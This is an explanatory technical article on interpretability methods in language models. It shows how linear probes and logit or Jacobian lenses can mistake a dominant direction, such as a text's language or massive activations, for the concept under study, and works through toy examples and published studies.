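# Testing whether an interpretability finding is an artefact of one dominant direction

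## What does it mean for a finding to rest on one dominant direction?

Interpretability researchers try to establish what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. A typical finding is that some layer of a large language model separates true statements from false ones, or tests from ordinary use. The tools behind such findings reduce thousands of internal numbers to a single score or a short list of words. Most of these tools are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add up the products, so a feature that changes the numbers a lot can outweigh one that changes them a little. A text's language and format often change them a lot. If the true texts in an experiment are mostly English and the false ones mostly French, a tool that responds only to language will appear to detect truth. Its result then rests on one dominant direction in the space of internal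 numbers, the one that separates English from French.

### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and process them through a series of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. According to Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this vector encodes little beyond the identity of the current token at the first layer. At the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding, W_U, converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token. The vector's value at a given layer and position is called an activation, written h.

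Individual entries of h rarely correspond to anything a person could name. Early researchers looked for features in single neurons, but Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that features may more generally correspond to directions, which are fixed proportions in which many entries change together. Formally, a direction is a unit vector u in activation space. The projection of h on u is the inner product u · h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. This number measures how far h extends along u.

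Explanations of why a model would keep one direction per concept are partly guesswork. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, uses an analogy with modular code. If many parts of a network produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, a shared direction is more efficient than a separate arrangement for each pair of parts. A concept that only one circuit writes and only one other circuit reads may have no shared direction.

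If two directions are perpendicular, moving h along one doesn't change its projection on the other. Many pairs aren't perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how much they overlap (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). A direction is dominant if it accounts for much of the variance in the activations, because projections on it differ widely from text to text, or if it supplies much of a method's score, and often it does both.

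### Probes and lenses

A probe predicts a label from an activation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) defines a linear probe as a direction w, which gives an activation h the score w · h. The length of w does not affect the sign of the scores or their ranking. One can judge a probe by its accuracy, which requires a threshold above which a score counts as "true", or by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

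Logistic regression finds w with an optimiser, which adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a set of labelled activations. The difference of means needs no optimiser and sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts goes into w, in proportion to the size of the difference, and the method doesn't separate the difference the researcher had in mind from the rest.

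Marks and Tegmark still had a good reason to prefer the difference of means. If the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for another feature that varies independently of truth, logistic regression will tilt w to reduce the interference. The resulting w classifies well but no longer points along truth. The difference of means stays on the truth direction because an independent feature averages out. In their experiments on the LLaMA-2 models, it classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and the directions it found had more causal influence on the models' answers. The argument requires the other feature to be independent of truth, because a feature correlated with truth in the data does not average out.

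When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark also multiply w by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives Fisher's linear discriminant. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explains the reason for this correction. A direction with a large gap between the class averages can still separate the classes poorly if the activations vary strongly along it within each class.

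No recipe shows whether the model uses what a probe finds. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats two older warnings about this. A probe can score well by memorising word identities, which is why researchers introduced control tasks with random labels. A probe can also decode a feature that plays no part in the model's predictions.

A lens uses the model's own output step to turn an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, so it needs no labels. The logit lens treats the activation h as if it were the final layer's output and computes softmax(W_U norm(h)), where norm is the model's final rescaling of the vector and softmax turns scores into probabilities. This assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and the lists from earlier layers make no sense to a reader.

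Anthropic published a correction for this, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in July 2026, along with a shorter account for general readers, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The J-lens computes softmax(W_U norm(J h)), where J is a matrix that translates from the layer in question to the final residual stream. To obtain it, the researchers work out how a tiny change to the activation at one position would alter the final residual stream at that position and at every later one. They then average these rates of change:

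J = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t ], with t′ ≥ t,

over positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text. The averaging has a purpose. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the particular role of that concept in that prompt.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, explain what the formula means for one token. Softmax preserves order, and the rescaling divides every token's score by the same positive number, so tokens are ranked only by the inner product of h with each token's fixed vector. A J-lens readout is therefore the sorted output of one linear probe per token, none trained on labels.

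Lenses use no labelled examples, so they can't inherit a skew from a labelled training set. According to the public review, the tuned lens, an earlier variant that fits a regression from intermediate to final activations, also picks up correlated concepts that later layers have yet to compute. It says the Jacobian largely leaves these out because it measures the effect of an infinitesimal change. But the lens vectors of different tokens overlap. If the vectors for all English words share a component, an activation with a large projection on that component raises the scores of all those words, whatever the text is about.

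### When a result is an artefact

Suppose a researcher applies a method to a set of activations and attributes the result to a concept, A. The result is an artefact of some other feature of the texts, B, if the method would have produced the same result on activations that carried information about B but none about A, because A and B are correlated in the data.

The claim that a finding rests on one dominant direction is about the result and the reason given for it. The model may still represent A in the same activations, where the method did not pick it up. A finding can also rest only partly on such a direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined published probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and found that a direction with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial fraction of each published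 score. The rest of each score needs another explanation.

A perfect AUROC doesn't show that a score depends only on its target. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) proves this by comparing two scores, T and T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. T is the target and N is a nuisance, Klein's word for an attribute that is distinct from the target but may correlate with it. Each is either 0 or 1. The mixed score, T + αN, is at least 1 for every positive example and at most α for every negative one, so it ranks all positives above all negatives, as T does. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only the mixed score changes when N changes and T is fixed.

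### An example with two axes

In an invented example, activations have two coordinates. Axis 1 represents language, with +10 for English and −10 for French. Axis 2 represents truth, with +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A researcher collects equal numbers of true and false statements, but by accident 90% of the true statements and only 10% of the false ones are in English.

The average true statement is at (8, 1), where the first coordinate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. The average false statement is at (−8, −1). The difference of means is therefore (16, 2), which points almost entirely along the language axis. A true English statement scores 16 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 162 and a false English one scores 158. A true French statement scores −158 and a false French one scores −162.

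With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies every English statement as true and every French one as false. This is right 90% of the time on the researcher's sample, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, on a balanced sample where English is equally common among true and false statements. Within each language, though, the probe scores every true statement above every false one (162 versus 158 in English, −158 versus −162 in French). Its scores therefore contain information about truth, but the language term is eighty times larger than the truth term. Subtracting the probe's component along axis 1 (called orthogonalising the probe against that axis) leaves (0, 2), which classifies every statement correctly.

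If we delete axis 2, the activations record only language. The difference of means becomes (16, 0), and the scores are 160 for English and −160 for French.

| | Activations carry language and truth | Activations carry language only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the skewed sample | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on a balanced sample | 50% | 50% |
| Order within each language | perfect | all ties |
| Accuracy with axis 1 removed | 100% | chance |

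A researcher who has only the 90% accuracy cannot tell which column describes her model. Testing on the balanced sample shows that this probe sorts by language, but she still can't tell, because the probe scores 50% there whether or not the model represents truth.

A ranking measure does somewhat better, though mainly because the example is free of noise. On the skewed sample the AUROC is 0.99 with a truth axis and 0.90 without one. Let the language coordinate vary within each language, with a standard deviation of just 1, and the weight of 16 turns that into a spread of 16 in the scores, against a gap of 4 between true and false. The AUROC in the world with a truth axis drops to 0.91. Within a language, the probe now places a true statement above a false one only 57% of the time. Removing axis 1 would still give 100%, since the noise goes with it. (In practice a researcher has to estimate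 the language direction, and the removal is never this clean.)

Logistic regression would have avoided this problem in the noiseless version. The four kinds of statement separate cleanly along axis 2, and training to convergence would find that axis. This depends on the coordinate for truth having no noise. When that coordinate is noisy, language also helps predict truth on the skewed sample, so a classifier trained for accuracy there should use it.

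A dominant direction can affect lens results in the same way. Suppose the tokens "true", "false", "vrai" and "faux" have the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A true English statement at (10, 1) then gives them scores of 11, 9, −9 and −11, so the correct word ranks first. But the two English words take the top two places for every English statement. A researcher who counts a success whenever the correct word is in the top two would therefore record 100% on English text, with or without axis 2.

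Klein reproduced this situation at a more realistic scale, first with synthetic vectors of 256 coordinates and then with real texts and two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one set of texts, made up of restaurant reviews, the target is the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance is the opinion of the food. The two agree 90% of the time in the most skewed training sample, as in the two-axis example. Klein trained many probes, using difference of means, logistic regression and a third linear method, and then scored reviews in which a writer had changed only the opinion of the food. Among Qwen probes with statistically equivalent AUROC, this change moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service, compared with 25% to 63% for Gemma. Across the study's four settings, the rank correlation between a probe's AUROC and its sensitivity to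 the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so choosing a probe with a higher AUROC does not reliably reduce that sensitivity.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because two language models decided which edits had left the service opinion unchanged, and they accepted only 41% of the edits to restaurant reviews. However, the ranking of the probes hardly changed under other filters, and most of the directional effect disappeared on training data without the correlation.

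The two-axis example uses perpendicular axes, but the directions for target and nuisance can overlap. When they do, a probe picks up the nuisance even from balanced training data. As Klein increased the overlap step by step in synthetic vectors, sensitivity to the nuisance rose by more than 0.8 of the gap between classes, while the AUROC of the standard probes changed by at most 0.03. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the two directions was between 0.65 and 0.83. A difference of means can therefore contain B even when the data are balanced.

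### Confound, step or cover

If a researcher finds that a result about A relies heavily on B, her conclusion should depend on how B is related to A. There are three possibilities.

B may be a confound, a feature that accompanies A in these texts but plays no part in how the model arrives at A. For Marks and Tegmark, a likely confound was the probability of the text itself. In their dataset of statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement correlated at 0.85, so a probe for plausible wording would have been mistaken for a probe for truth. They therefore added negated statements, for which the correlation was −0.63. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. They also tried training on nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. Ruling out one confound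 does not rule out others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall and fail when judging a statement requires computing and storing intermediate results, which suggests that the direction tracks something narrower than truth.

B may instead be a step by which the model computes A. The public review discusses the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". To answer "Paris" by the obvious route, a model first has to identify France. A probe trained in the middle layers to predict the answer "Paris" might then get its whole score from a France direction, and lose all of it when a researcher removes that direction. It would be a mistake to call the finding an artefact, because the model uses France to get to Paris. Anthropic's evidence for such a step is causal. In the relevant layers,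 swapping the representation of the intermediate concept changed the model's answer more effectively than swapping that of the answer. In the review's own replication on a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer had the larger effect. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris are linearly related in that model. If so, the apparent step may be little more than an overlap between two directions.

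Klein's study compares a confound with a plausible step on the same Amazon reviews. Words like "not" and "never" help to express a negative opinion, and they occur in 64% of negative training reviews and 30% of positive ones. Words like "I" and "my" don't, and they occur about equally often in both (66% and 68%). Klein then resampled the training data so that each attribute in turn agreed with sentiment 90% of the time. The typical competitive probe came to depend more on the first person than on negation. Adding or removing a first-person word shifted its sentiment score in the expected direction by 12% to 17% of the gap between classes, compared with 5% to 6% for negation. The systematic effect of the first person disappeared when the training data was balanced. Edits to negation, however, moved individual scores by about the same absolute amount however Klein sampled the training data.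 Klein suggests that replacing "not good" with "bad" sharpens the opinion a little, and a sentiment probe should respond to such a change.

The remaining possibility is that B hides a real signal for A, which can lead to a false negative. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) created this situation deliberately. The paper studied methods for finding a model's knowledge without labels, including contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. Any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet that condition, even one unrelated to truth. If the probe outputs 1 for the statement and 0 for its negation when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent, the loss is exactly zero.

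"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" describes an experiment in which a model was asked for the sentiment of film reviews, with either "Banana" or "Shed" appended to each prompt at random. Because the words were random, they were not confounded with sentiment. Yet every unsupervised method's accuracy on sentiment fell from high values to 50%, and many of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search (CCS) separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts with 100% accuracy. A plot of the activations' principal components still showed the prompts grouped by sentiment, though less strongly than by the random word. Someone who had looked only at the 50% accuracy might have concluded that the model did not represent sentiment. Similarly, when the prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the methods recovered Alice's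 opinion.

In the two-axis example, language is a confound in both columns, and it also hides the truth axis in the column that has one. Removing the language direction raises accuracy from 90% to 100% in that column and lowers it to chance in the other. A fall is harder to interpret than a rise, because accuracy would drop in the same way whether the model computed A by way of B or B merely happened to accompany A in the sample. Statisticians face the same problem when a third variable changes the relation between two others. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) shows that a mediator (here, a step) and a confounder are statistically identical, and that only conceptual grounds can distinguish them. The researcher therefore needs other knowledge, either about how the dataset came to be as it is or about what the model does when someone intervenes on B.

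## Why do a few directions dominate a model's activations and readouts?

The two-axis example assumed that language was ten times larger than truth. Trained models contain much bigger imbalances, and some are unrelated to what a text is about. A large component that is nearly the same in every activation pushes every readout towards the same answer, while one that changes from text to text determines which texts a method can tell apart.

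### Coordinates that control similarity

Transformer activations look oddly alike when researchers compare them by cosine similarity, the inner product of two activations divided by the product of their lengths. Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that any two words are almost perfectly similar by this measure in the final layer of GPT-2. Anisotropy here means the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens. A large mean vector shared by all activations would produce high anisotropy. If every activation is m + d, where m is the shared mean and d is unrelated across tokens, the expected cosine is roughly |m|² / (|m|² + |d|²), which approaches 1 as m grows.

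An inner product is a sum over coordinates, so the average cosine splits into one contribution per coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed these contributions for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models with 768 coordinates each (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet). Between one and five coordinates dominated the average cosine in the later layers. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of it. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate contributed much more than a tenth.

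In XLNet's final layer, coordinate 667 has an average value of 180, while the other 767 coordinates average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Together, those 767 coordinates add about 460 to the squared length of an activation, and coordinate 667 adds 180² = 32,400. Two tokens whose other coordinates are unrelated therefore have a cosine of about 32,400 / 32,860, or 0.986. The cosine would be 1 if the other coordinates were identical and 0.972 if they were exactly opposite, so those 767 coordinates can change it by less than 0.03.

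This assumes that coordinate 667 is 180 for both tokens. If that were always so, the measure would still be usable, because a constant offset narrows the range of the cosines but the most similar pairs still have the highest ones. If the coordinate is instead 90 for one of the two tokens, the cosine of an unrelated pair falls from 0.986 to 0.966. Chance variation in the ordinary coordinates typically changes the cosine by only about 0.0005, a fortieth of that drop. When coordinate 667 varies like this between tokens, the differences in cosine between pairs therefore mostly reflect that coordinate.

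Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. With one coordinate deleted, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's final layer and 5% in BERT's second-to-last layer. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate deleted and 23% with three. In Word2Vec, they explained 99.8% with one deleted.

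A coordinate can dominate a similarity measure while having little effect on the model's predictions. The same researchers set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity were not the ones that affected predictions most, though the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. The large coordinates correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. Standardising the activations (subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity.

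However, standardising treats each coordinate separately, so it does not remove a dominant direction made up of small contributions from hundreds of coordinates. Each of those coordinates varies by an ordinary amount, and the direction is large only because they vary together.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case. It uses "activation" to mean a single entry of the vector, and calls an entry massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. At a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 entries are massive. The largest is 2,622, and the median magnitude is 0.2. The massive entries are always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer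 30.

Sun and colleagues changed the massive entries only at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values left perplexity on WikiText at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model's performance therefore depends on these entries but hardly on how they vary between texts, so Sun and colleagues compare them to the constant bias term in a linear equation. The entries also draw most of the attention in later layers to the tokens that carry them.

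Massive activations differ from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues counted 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates had massive activations. Outlier features affect comparisons between ordinary tokens, while massive activations mainly affect analyses that use the first token or average over positions. In a text of 100 tokens, one entry of 2,622 raises its coordinate's average by 26, and this increase is about 130 times the median magnitude.

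Newer models still have massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how those in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, beyond the range of a common 16-bit number format, which produced infinite values. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the origin of massive activations in six models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In each model, a single coordinate of the input to one feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) controls whether massive activations emerge.

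The researchers' main example is LLaMA-3.2-1B, which they tested on sequences of five tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In the sequence they show, coordinate 894 of the network's input was 8.8 at the first token, and every other coordinate was below 2. They then fed the network vectors of random numbers. It produced massive activations when the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. For large inputs, the output grows with the square of the number in coordinate 894, so a moderate value is enough to produce an output in the hundreds. Since both the token sequences and the vectors were random, the meaning of a text can't be what triggers the effect.

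Massive activations persist, but they are rare at ordinary tokens, so their persistence doesn't show how far single coordinates still control similarity there. The four transformers in the cosine study are small and old by now.

A constant component m affects probes and lenses differently. Taking a difference of means cancels m, because it is in both averages. The constant can still shift all of a probe's scores by the same amount, which can make a fixed threshold wrong but doesn't change the ranking. A lens doesn't subtract m, so the constant can change which tokens rank highest.

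### The leading term of a lens

The J-lens multiplies an activation h by the matrix J and compares the result with a fixed vector w_q for each token q. The singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

J = Σ s_i u_i v_iᵀ

The v_i are perpendicular unit directions in the intermediate layer, the u_i are perpendicular unit directions in the final layer, and s_i is the factor by which J stretches whatever lies along v_i. The score of token q is then, up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the order,

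Σ s_i (v_i · h)(u_i · w_q).

In the leading term, s_1 (v_1 · h)(u_1 · w_q), only the last factor depends on the token. If this term outweighs the others, the lens ranks the vocabulary by u_1 · w_q when v_1 · h is positive, and in the reverse order when it is negative. The prompt then affects the ranking only through the sign of v_1 · h.

Suppose a lens for a vision model has two pieces, with s_1 = 10 and s_2 = 1. The projection v_1 · h is 3 for photographs and −3 for drawings, while v_2 · h is 4 for bicycles and −4 for pianos.

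| Token | u_1 · w_q | u_2 · w_q | Score, photo of a bicycle | Score, photo of a piano | Score, drawing of a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "photo" | 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 15 | −15 |
| "bicycle" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| "piano" | 0.2 | −0.5 | 4 | 8 | −8 |
| "drawing" | −0.5 | 0 | −15 | −15 | 15 |

The activation contains information about the object every time, and the lens always ranks the right object above the wrong one. But the top token names the medium, so someone who reads only the first entry of each list would conclude that the model hasn't recognised the object.

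A large s_1 does not guarantee this outcome. If real activations have almost no projection on v_1, the leading term stays small. If u_1 · w_q is the same for every token, the term shifts all scores equally and doesn't change their order.

### What averaging over contexts selects

J is an average over many prompts and positions, and Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, derive which directions acquire large singular values in such an average. Imagine nudging an activation along a unit direction v and recording the resulting change in the final layer, at each later position and in each context. The length of Jv, which is how strongly the lens responds to v, is the product of three quantities:

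|Jv| = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the recorded changes. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the changes at different later positions point in different directions and cancel. The context coherence ρ_c(v) does the same for changes in different contexts. The largest singular value, s_1, is the maximum of the product of these three quantities over all v.

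Averaging therefore favours directions whose effect on the output is strong, steady from one token to the next, and the same in every context. This suits Anthropic's aim of finding concepts a model can put into words in general. But it also favours directions for broad properties of a document, such as its language, which plausibly has all three features.

The product does not depend on how much the activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove with a two-dimensional example that the direction a lens reads can carry almost none of the variance. Nudges along both axes produce changes of equal size, but along axis 2 the change flips sign across positions and contexts, so averaging leaves only axis 1. The activations can still have variance β along axis 1 and 1 along axis 2. The lens then reads only axis 1, which carries a share β/(1 + β) of the variance, and β can be arbitrarily small.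 For small β, principal component analysis, the usual tool for finding high-variance directions, would rank axis 1 last. To find what dominates a lens, an analyst has to decompose J and then check the projections of real activations on J's leading directions.

Averaging also doesn't have to produce one dominant direction. Another of their constructions shows that if each context has a few strong directions, but these differ at random between contexts, the average Jacobian stretches all directions about equally. In four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, they found that the average Jacobian looked different from the individual ones.

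Their predictions about ordering have so far passed tests only on toy models. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables, and in each test made either magnitude, lag coherence or context coherence differ between the variables. When magnitude differed, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every training run. When lag coherence differed, the ranking departed from the prediction in only one run, at one layer. The results for context coherence were noisier. In that test, several lens directions also aligned with something other than the hidden variables, mainly whether the current token revealed them, so even in a toy model a lens direction may track the format of the input.

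*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a competing account of the averaged Jacobian. It shows that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian would be exactly the best linear predictor of the final-layer activations. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, partly because of massive activations. But Yan and colleagues include a correction for non-Gaussian activations and measured its size in Qwen3-8B, where the error was largest in early layers.

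They also found that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's squared size, so a few positions can dominate J before anyone applies it to a prompt. Keeping only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions made the lens better at reading out intermediate concepts, which suggests that much of the rest was noise.

### Subtracting a reference mean

Centring removes the constant component before the readout. The analyst averages the activations over a set of reference inputs and applies the lens to h − μ, where μ is that average. In the invented example, if half the reference inputs are photographs of bicycles and half are photographs of pianos, the scores for a bicycle photograph are 2 for "bicycle", 0 for "photo" and "drawing", and −2 for "piano".

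Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the J-lens to models that process images and text. At image positions, tokens such as "photo" and "image" ranked near the top for almost every picture, and the name of the object ranked well below them. Huang and Wang assumed that the activations of different images share a large component, so they subtracted the average activation over ordinary photographs. The uninformative tokens then tended to drop out of the top ranks.

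They measured the gain from centring on 128 images of 32 kinds of object, using a late layer of Qwen3-VL-8B. Their score was pass@10, here the share of images for which the lens's top ten tokens included some form of the object's name. When they applied the lens to the average of the activations over all image positions, centring raised pass@10 from 0.8% (1 image) to 69.5% (89 images). This is good evidence that the activations already contained information about the object and that a shared component had hidden it.

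When they instead read each position separately and kept every token's highest score, centring lowered pass@10 from 6.3% to 1.6%, but this was a drop from 8 images to 2, too few to support a firm conclusion. One possible cause is the final rescaling, which brings every vector to a standard length. This would magnify the noise at positions where the subtraction left little, and taking the highest score would then collect noise from every position. Centring was also unnecessary at the last position before the model's answer, where the plain readout already worked well.

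Centring can throw away things that are true. "Photo" is a correct description of a photograph, and Huang and Wang call it uninformative because they wanted the object. If every reference prompt is a test question, subtracting their average removes whatever the model represents about being tested, and a researcher who then finds no such concept has deleted it herself. Something shared by all inputs can also be essential to the model, as massive activations are. It disappears from a centred readout although the model fails without it. (Huang and Wang followed the J-lens's reference code in leaving out the first 16 positions when fitting their lenses, which would exclude massive activations at the starting token but not those at a later full stop.)

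The wrong reference set can even make the problem worse. If the average comes from photographs, a drawing's projection on v_1 goes from −3 to −6. The score of "drawing" doubles to 30, and the score of "bicycle" falls from −4 to −10.

### When the dominant feature varies

If half the reference set is photographs and half is drawings, the average projection on v_1 is 0, so centring does not change the leading term. This problem arose in unsupervised probing some years before the J-lens.

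Contrast-consistent search already includes centring. Before training, it subtracts the average activation of all statements from each statement, and that of all negations from each negation, so the probe can't simply detect which of the two it has been given. Besides requiring the probabilities p⁺ (for a statement) and p⁻ (for its negation) to add up to one, the loss penalises a probe for leaving both near one half:

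(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Suppose that truth moves one coordinate by 1, in opposite directions for a statement and its negation, and that an irrelevant feature moves another coordinate by 10 in the same way. A probe that gives truth a weight of 1 outputs probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of 0.07. With the same weight on the irrelevant feature, the loss is about two billionths. A weight of 10 on truth would give the same loss, so the loss function is not inherently biased towards either feature. But an optimiser starts from small weights, where the loss is ten times steeper along the larger feature.

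This is a simplified account of why Farquhar and colleagues' probes picked up "Banana" and "Shed" instead of sentiment. Centring did not prevent this, because each word occurred in about half of the prompts. An unintended feature like Alice's opinion is harder to notice than a random word because it resembles the knowledge the researcher was looking for.

A probe trained on sentiment labels would not have picked up the random word in the Banana experiment, because the word doesn't help to predict sentiment. Unsupervised probes and lenses are built without reference to the concept the researcher has in mind, so a feature can dominate their output merely by being large.

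## When does the language of the text explain what a lens or probe shows?

A text's language is a natural candidate for a dominant direction, because it affects almost every token and a model can't predict the next word without it. It is also central to a dispute about lenses. When researchers apply a lens to a model processing French or Chinese, the middle layers often yield English words, and some researchers have concluded from this that multilingual models "think in English".

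### How activations record language

The simplest way to find language in activations is to average them separately for each language, which treats language as a constant offset. The directions along which these averages differ form a language subspace. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this method to eleven languages, whose averages can differ along at most ten directions, and compares it with a second method that holds the content fixed. For each problem in a translated set, the second method averages the activations of all the translations and subtracts that average from each one. It then finds the directions along which the remainders vary most, to detect a shift that recurs whenever a problem changes language.

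Both methods capture more than language, since a translation also changes the wording and how the text splits into tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore compares the two subspaces with random directions and with the directions of highest variance, which can be found without language labels. If the high-variance directions behave like the language subspace, the behaviour isn't specific to language.

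The language component can be large. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) examines multilingual-e5-large, a model that turns texts into vectors for search, and finds that the vectors cluster by language. Keeping only the units associated with language preserved the clusters, and suppressing those units weakened them. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a kind that can exaggerate clusters. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in models that generate text, each language's activations occupy their own fairly low-dimensional region in the first and last few layers but spread over many more dimensions in the middle layers.

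The subspaces that encode language and concept may also overlap. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) measures this overlap by building one subspace from differences between translations of the same sentence and another from differences between concepts within one language. The more the two overlap, the harder it is to change an activation's language without changing its concept.

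Token vectors record language too. In an idealised lens, each token's vector is the sum of a concept part and a part shared by all tokens of its language, e_EN for English and e_FR for French. An activation is likewise the sum of a concept part, an offset z for the language of the text, and a component m that is the same in every activation. If the concept parts are perpendicular to everything else, "book" and "livre" receive the same score for their concept, and "book" ranks higher whenever

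(m + z) · e_EN > (m + z) · e_FR.

Suppose a French text is about a book. The concept adds 5 to the scores of "book" and "livre". The constant m adds 3 to every English token, and z adds 2 to every French one. "Book" then scores 8, "livre" 7 and the unrelated word "dog" 3. The lens ranks the right concept first but in the wrong language, even though the concept part raises the English and French words equally.

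### The evidence for thinking in English

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reported the experiment that started the dispute. It tested the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave a fifth French word for the model to translate. In other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a sentence.

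The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation. This let them read the probabilities of, say, 花 and "flower" directly from the logit lens at each layer. In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. All three models showed this pattern when translating and when filling gaps. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word.

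Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama-2's middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages. They didn't conclude that the model first translates into English.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) made the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a representation space closest to English. They had each of four models generate 720 sentences and checked, for every word, whether its English equivalent appeared in the logit lens. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages. Nouns and verbs accounted for most of these matches, and words like "the" and "of" for much less, at least in Llama and Aya. Some matches in Dutch or French are ambiguous because the word is spelled the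 same in English ("water" is also Dutch), but Mandarin doesn't have this problem. The score counts only English equivalents, so it can't show whether German equivalents would have appeared nearly as often.

Schut and colleagues' steering experiment goes further, because it changes what the model writes. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. A vector for love, for instance, could be the activation for "love" minus the activation for "hate". They built such vectors in several languages and counted how often a steered model produced a coherent sentence containing the target word. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

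A constant English offset can't explain this result, because it cancels in the subtraction. But a model trained on far more English than Dutch may separate love from hate more cleanly in English, which would leave more noise in the Dutch vector. English vectors would then work better even if the concept space were not tied to any language. Schut and colleagues found that vectors for one concept were fairly similar across languages, but that part of the remaining difference was due to language. Language is therefore more than a constant offset in these models, and the idealised sum above is only approximately right.

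### What else an English token can mean

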